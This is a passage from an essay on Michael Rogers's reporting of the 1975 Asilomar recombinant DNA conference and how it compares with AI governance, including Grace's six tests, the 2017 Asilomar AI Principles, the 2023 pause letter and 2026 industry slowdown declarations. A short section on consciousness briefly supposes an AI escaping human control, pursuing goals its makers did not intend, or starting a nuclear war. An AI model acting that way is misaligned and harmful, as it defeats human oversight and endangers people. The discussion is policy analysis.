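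Containment could not settle that question, because a laboratory could keep every bacterium safely inside and still develop the methods that worried Sinsheimer. Rogers therefore weakened the book by leaving the ethics of the decision-making to the end. The reviewer complained that for most of the book he kept to the scientists' own view of the problem, which they had largely defined as one of preventing escapes.

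Medawar had an answer to Sinsheimer, though he did not name him. People have known for centuries how to change animals by selective breeding and could have used the same method to divide humanity into a clever caste and a docile one, but nobody has seriously tried. Medawar asked why we should expect anyone to do by difficult and expensive genetic engineering what they had not done by an easier method.

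This is a good reply to the fear of a government breeding a caste of slaves, but a weaker one to Sinsheimer. Selective breeding of people would take generations and require control over who had children with whom, so the fact that nobody has done it may only show that it is impractical. Altering genes directly would remove some of those obstacles. Medawar himself pointed out that breeding works on differences that already exist in a population, whereas genetic engineering can change an individual's genes.

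His argument about accidents was stronger. He quoted Roy Curtiss, who in 1974 had wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's. After much work with laboratory strains of *E. coli*, Curtiss had concluded that putting foreign DNA into them was no danger to anyone. Curtiss's change of mind is more persuasive than Watson's impatience because Curtiss had started out so cautious.

Medawar also argued that accidental dangers should be reconsidered once engineers could make bacteria do something useful on purpose, such as produce human insulin. That was an odd test, since accidents don't require much skill. Researchers met it within a year, when the company Genentech and its collaborators announced in September 1978 that they had made human insulin in bacteria.

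### How historians use Rogers, and what he could not see

Watson apparently bore Rogers no grudge for his portrayal of him at Asilomar, since in 1981 he and John Tooze reprinted the article in *The DNA Story*, a documentary history of gene cloning. Kirkus Reviews listed Rogers's piece among the book's few "gems" sandwiched between turgid legal and government documents. Fredrickson's history also draws on *Biohazard*.

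Cobb called Rogers's coverage "magisterial" in 2025, and said that his own report on the anniversary meeting could not match it. He agrees with Rogers that outside pressure was important, and writes that the scientists accepted reform because they feared harsher federal regulation. But he adds two facts missing from Rogers's account of the meeting, one about a patent and the other about the Soviet delegates.

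Berg had discovered the patent application, from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, shortly before the conference. Cobb thought publicity about it would have made self-regulation look like a way to get rich quick. That would have been unfair to most of the people in the chapel, who had never heard of the application. But it changes how Stanford looks, because the university was claiming rights over a method while one of its own professors chaired the debate about its safety.

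The secrecy was partly routine. When Rogers asked about General Electric's application in Schenectady, a patent examiner said he could not even acknowledge that it existed. But the Patent Office's confidentiality did not prevent Stanford from telling Berg. By the autumn of 1977 Park and Thacher were openly mentioning the two universities' applications. Stanford received its patent in December 1980, six months after the Chakrabarty ruling.

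Industry also had a more visible presence at Asilomar. Cobb says that scientists from Merck, Searle and General Electric attended. Rogers later described the meeting as a bubble, which fits its isolation from the public much better than its relations with industry.

The historian Susan Wright goes further than Cobb. In 1976, as a faculty member at the University of Michigan, she challenged plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory there, which led to a two-day public forum with an audience of more than 600. In an email that appears in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. She thinks the organisers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses.

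The timing gives Wright some support, because the Berg letter had asked the NIH for an advisory committee and guidelines seven months before the conference. But the timing doesn't show why the organisers left those subjects out, and it is also consistent with Berg's explanation that they had too little time. Wright also belongs to the advocacy group Biosafety Now and took part in the dispute herself. Her account is still a useful corrective to Rogers's, since a reporter watching people argue in a chapel could easily miss what they had settled beforehand.

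The Soviet delegates are a more disturbing case. The Soviet Union had just begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that the "affable" members of its delegation were involved. He does not say what each of them did, so their roles could have varied a good deal. The conference had not discussed biological weapons, partly because a recent international convention appeared to have dealt with them.

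This makes the narrow agenda look worse than it did in 1975. The scientists at Asilomar wrote their rules assuming that everyone wanted to keep dangerous organisms from escaping and needed only to agree on how. Weakened bacteria and air locks offered no protection against a government that wanted to make a more dangerous germ and release it deliberately. Rogers had no realistic way of finding out about the programme, and Western governments did not learn its scale until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

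## Asilomar as a model for AI, and Rogers's own comparison

Writers on artificial intelligence who look back at Asilomar know that the accidents the scientists feared never happened, which makes it hard to judge what the conference achieved. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace (2015) took up this problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had told the institute why preparing for those dangers looked unpromising to him. Grace wanted to know whether any successful effort had started with the same disadvantages, so she turned his objections into six tests and applied them to recombinant DNA.

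### Grace's six tests

| Test | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Compared with AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the danger new? | Partly. The organisms would be new, but biologists already knew about mutants and about species introduced from other continents | Less new than AI |
| Did few respected scientists worry? | No. Leading molecular biologists raised the alarm, though others disagreed | Different: AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk |
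| Was the danger complicated to predict? | Yes. It called for virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, and most participants probably lacked some of these | About the same |
| Did the precautions help only against this danger? | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Hard to compare |
| Was it hard to learn from mistakes? | Yes. Nobody could call back an escaped organism | Similar |
| Did people act fifteen years or more ahead? | No. They were worried about experiments they could already do | Different: most AI risk work looked that far ahead |

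Grace thought the last test showed the biggest difference. David Baltimore said the people at Asilomar spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

The two clear differences have both shrunk since 2015. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development. If the dangers that Grace's colleagues were preparing for are coming, they are also eleven years closer. On her tests, AI looks more like recombinant DNA now than it did when she wrote. But the resemblance is weakest in who owns the research, which none of her six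 tests covers.

Grace wrote that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, but that it could still have been a real risk in 1975 given what people knew then, just as a house that never burns down may have been worth insuring. She found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She tentatively supposed that the concern was worth acting on, since most of the relevant scientists had thought so.

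Rogers's reporting calls for caution about that inference. The scientists at Asilomar also feared legislation and lawsuits, so the final vote is poor evidence of how dangerous they thought the bacteria were. The moratorium is better evidence, because they followed it for months before any lawyer had frightened them.

Grace also asked whether the precautions would have worked against a serious danger. If organisms escaped from a laboratory about once a month and safety rules halved the chance of escape, the rules would halve the harm from organisms that cause a brief stomach ache. But if the first escape would destroy civilisation, the rules would delay that by about a month. The weakened *E. coli* that scientists developed after the conference also turned out to be hardier than they had believed.

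She was unsure whether the group could have stopped the research if it had looked too dangerous. Its members wanted to continue their experiments and keep regulators away, and many felt that nobody should constrain science. Much of what Rogers saw supports her doubt. The rules passed after the organisers had found a way for most of the work to go ahead.

### The 2017 principles and the 2023 letter

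The Future of Life Institute, founded by technology entrepreneurs and academics in 2014, chose the same conference grounds for a meeting on AI in January 2017. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes the meeting as invitation-only and lasting two and a half days. It produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and long-term issues.

The 2017 principles share the 1975 conference's name but have little of its detail. A biologist could look up an experiment in the 1975 statement and find out whether it needed gloves or an air lock. Someone who signs the 2017 principles agrees, for example, that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources," which is harder to check than whether a lab has an air lock. The principles also had no equivalent of the NIH, which turned the 1975 statement into conditions for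 its grants.

The order of events also differed. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in 1974 so that scientists would have time to meet and write rules. The Future of Life Institute held its meeting first and asked for a pause six years later. Its open letter of March 2023, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", came out about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months while experts worked out safety protocols.

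More than 30,000 people have signed the 2023 AI letter. Only eleven signed the Berg letter, but they had more power over the outcome, because several of them did the experiments it covered and they knew most of the other people who could. Few of the 30,000 controlled the training of a giant AI model. Grace reports that scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, whereas the leading AI companies carried on after the 2023 letter.

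### Rogers's essay of June 2023

Rogers's 1975 article seems to have had very little influence on writing about AI governance. Grace does not list it among her references. Blue and Hogan cite it once, without quoting it, as one of ten works that criticise Asilomar for relying on technical experts and confining the discussion to technical matters. This is a slightly odd use of Rogers, who reported how closed the meeting was but later judged its rules favourably.

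He gave that verdict in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, an essay that the Los Angeles Times published on 25 June 2023. The author's note describes his 1975 article as "fly-on-the-wall coverage", but the essay uses hardly any scenes from the article. It makes a general argument instead, starting with the letters of 1974 and 2023.

Rogers called the 1974 letter a first in the history of science, which is about right if he meant a public request to stop experiments. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had urged colleagues to withhold their findings on nuclear fission, but as Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* points out, he was trying to restrict information, not research. Rogers was less accurate about the March 2023 letter, which he quoted as warning of an "AI extinction event". The letter's actual wording referred to nonhuman minds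 that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." He may have been thinking of the statement that Hinton and Bengio signed two months later.

He then argued that in both cases a fairly specific worry came to stand for much wider ones. Berg's group had worried about accidentally creating new diseases. Opponents of genetic engineering later imagined a virus that killed only one racial group, engineered salmon that wrecked coastal ecosystems, and intelligence enhancement for the unborn children of the rich. After the 2023 letter, people talked about total surveillance, nuclear war started by a military AI, misinformation and mass unemployment.

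This fits recombinant DNA better than AI. The Berg letter named two types of experiment, while the 2023 letter already covered the future of humanity, so the worry had little room to grow. Even with recombinant DNA, not all the wider fears came later. Grace thinks concerns about human genetic engineering and biological weapons may have helped motivate the conference, although the organisers kept both off the agenda.

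Rogers then gave his view of why the scientists agreed. They had careers and unfinished work at stake, he wrote, but they also feared that Congress would write much heavier-handed rules if they didn't write their own. He left out the lawyers and their talk of lawsuits. This omission matters for the comparison with AI because an injured person can sue under existing law, while Congress must pass a new law before it can restrain anyone.

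The NIH then codified the guidelines and enforced them through its grants. Rogers wrote that the rules "have worked well enough" and that fifty years had passed without a genetic engineering disaster. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the rules worked, because if the dangers were close to non-existent, as Grace found, there would probably have been no disaster under much looser rules either.

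Rogers thought AI would be harder to govern than recombinant DNA. Much of the research takes place in private companies, from tiny start-ups to multinationals, which he considered harder to regulate than universities. Existing laws on cybercrime, privacy and discrimination already cover many of the feared harms, so it was unclear how many new laws were needed. He also expected politicians to write the rules this time. The European Parliament had passed its draft AI Act that month, and researchers were already calling it too strict.

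Rogers ended with some reassurance, predicting that AI would become more complicated, as genetics had, and that this would leave "plenty of time" to decide what to do about it. Genetics had proved far more complicated than anyone expected in the 1970s. Many diseases involve hundreds of genes, diet and stress can change how genes function, and RNA does much more than carry messages.

### Does a dangerous AI have to be conscious?

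The reassurance depends on Rogers's claim that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had enough self-awareness to ignore its creators' wishes and act in its own interests. Consciousness took millions of years to evolve, and he thought it presumptuous to expect engineers to reproduce it in a few decades.

His own examples count against this. An AI could start a nuclear war for a deranged military commander, or through a fault, without having any interests of its own. The bacteria that worried Robert Pollack in 1971 had no awareness, and nobody at Asilomar thought an organism needed desires to be dangerous.

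Rogers might have meant consciousness in a weaker sense, perhaps only that the system could represent its own situation and pursue a goal its makers had not intended. It is more plausible that an AI would need these abilities to escape human control. But engineers could build such a system without explaining why anyone has experiences, so the mystery of consciousness would then be no reason to worry less.

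The analogy with genetics has a similar problem. The genome's complexity delayed scientists' understanding of it much more than their use of genes. Genentech and its collaborators had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, when most of the puzzles on Rogers's list were still ahead. If AI follows the same course, people will have powerful systems long before they understand them, so the analogy offers little reassurance.

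The declarations of September 2026 also count against Rogers. If complexity had been holding AI back, the biggest laboratories would have had little reason to endorse a slower pace. Their endorsement makes it unwise to count on decades of delay, though declarations don't measure progress, the companies may have had other motives, and none of this shows that AI will threaten human survival. Rogers did hedge by adding that if overestimating AI made people too cautious, that would be a good thing.

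### Companies that want to slow down

Rogers's point about private industry has held up much better, though the number of companies may not be the main difficulty. Only four laboratories were involved in the September 2026 declarations, and four companies should find it easier to agree than the 140 biologists at Asilomar. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both thought development needed to slow down.

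However, the companies are competitors, and the law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion. At Asilomar, lawyers warned scientists about the legal risk of going ahead carelessly. Companies that agree to hold back together must also consider the legal risk of stopping. Berg could telephone a rival laboratory and suggest that they both hold off without having customers who could accuse him of fixing the market.

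The comparison was popular again by October 2026, when KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (2026) and Fountain's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026) both presented the biologists' pause as a possible guide. Fountain described AI as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. The biologists had a version of this problem, since anyone who broke the moratorium might have published first. They had to trust each other for about seven months, until the NIH could make its grants conditional on compliance.

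Grace found that biotechnology companies generally followed the NIH guidelines although they were not required to. That is the best evidence against Rogers's pessimism about industry, but it may not apply well to AI. The NIH soon relaxed its rules, so following them became easier every year. An AI company that slows down may give up its lead, and nobody can promise that slowing down will become easier.

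Berg doubted that his method would work for an industry. In a 2008 article, which Blue and Hogan quote, he advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to make common cause with the public as early as possible, warning that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

### Who gets to define the problem

Berg's critics think the model was already faulty when the research was publicly funded. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy for a while, but that it has ended in "reactive distrust". In earlier work he argued that citizens should shape a technology according to their own ideas of the public good rather than leave it to those who stand to profit.

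Even Roy Curtiss, one of the more cautious participants, concedes part of this. He told Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the scientists were "essentially evaluating their own work". In 2000 the law professor Alexander Capron organised another meeting on Asilomar's legacy, with philosophers, historians and officials as well as scientists. Blue and Hogan recount that the participants agreed the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised, commercial interests were too strong, and disputes over genetically modified food had shown that scientists could not settle public concerns by declaring a product safe.

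Blue and Hogan argue that the AI version leaves the public out, strengthens the industry's control of AI governance, and promotes longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. The leading critics of AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended the 2017 meeting nor signed the 2023 letter. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues answered the letter with a statement objecting that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

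The second charge is the strongest, since the 2017 meeting was by invitation and outsiders could read the principles but had no part in drafting them. The first is less convincing, because although Blue and Hogan say the meeting focused on doomsday speculation, the programme they describe also had sessions on people losing their incomes to automation and on making legal systems fairer. The third is hard to reconcile with a letter that asked the industry to stop its most valuable work for six months, though companies could ignore the request and still get credit for discussing it.

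They also draw too sharp a contrast with 1975, when, in their view, scientists kept to the risks they knew best. Rogers's article is good evidence against this. Ephraim Anderson's show of hands revealed that the plasmid panel knew a great deal about plasmids but rather little about epidemics. This supports a different criticism, that the organisers chose the wrong experts as well as too few members of the public.

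Defenders reply that the narrowness made agreement possible. Berg credited the conference's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. He also thought that scientists earned public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own research before anyone else did. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats this as a performance in the philosopher John Austin's sense, an act done by speaking, such as making a promise. By announcing their restraint in front of witnesses, the scientists took responsibility before outsiders could impose it on them.

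A promise of this kind is worth more when somebody can enforce it. Within sixteen months of the conference, the NIH had turned the biologists' promise into conditions for funding. The heads of the AI companies also made their declarations in public, but no funder was prepared to do the same with them.

Another defence concerns research culture more than the meeting itself. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* rejects the choice between strict outside regulation and leaving scientists alone, and looks at how research culture steers technology. Asilomar changed that culture. Grace notes that scientists from other fields had been rushing into the work without training in handling microbes, and that the new rules forced them to learn. This was probably the most useful result of the conference, and would have been worth having even if recombinant DNA had been harmless.

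Some people remember the conference as a mistake for the opposite reason. Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning of the 2025 anniversary meeting, told participants there were three competing stories about 1975. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists them as a model of self-governance, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist exercise that excluded people. James Watson would have agreed with the second, and he was right that the hazards were smaller than his colleagues feared, but in February 1975 he had no better evidence than they did.

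Issues in Science and Technology gives a better answer to the choice between experts and the public by pointing out that biotechnology had both. The scientists' rules were a small part of a longer process. After Cambridge set up its review board, civic groups in six other places, from Ann Arbor to San Diego, worked on their own rules, and none simply adopted the NIH guidelines. Cambridge passed its ordinance in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies in any case, but public scrutiny clearly did not drive them away.

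(The same essay has the Asilomar conference recommending a longer moratorium. In fact the participants voted that "the pause is over".)

A city has less power over AI than over recombinant DNA. Cambridge could regulate the DNA research because the hazard was in a building in the city, and the neighbours would have suffered first from a leak. A company can train a model in one state and sell it everywhere, so a local board could inspect the data centre but would have no say over what the model does. The nearest equivalent would have to be national or international, and would lose much of what made the Cambridge board work, such as residents who could question the researchers face to face twice a week.

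Rogers's report offers evidence to both defenders and critics of Asilomar. Defenders can cite Maxine Singer's challenge to Watson in front of reporters, and Sydney Brenner's question about hazard, as signs that scientists were willing to challenge each other openly. They can add that the most impatient scientists lost the vote. Critics can point to the lawyers, who seem to have done more in one evening to focus the scientists' attention than two days of research talks had. But the organisers had invited the lawyers, whereas the conference never discussed the open letter from Science for the People.
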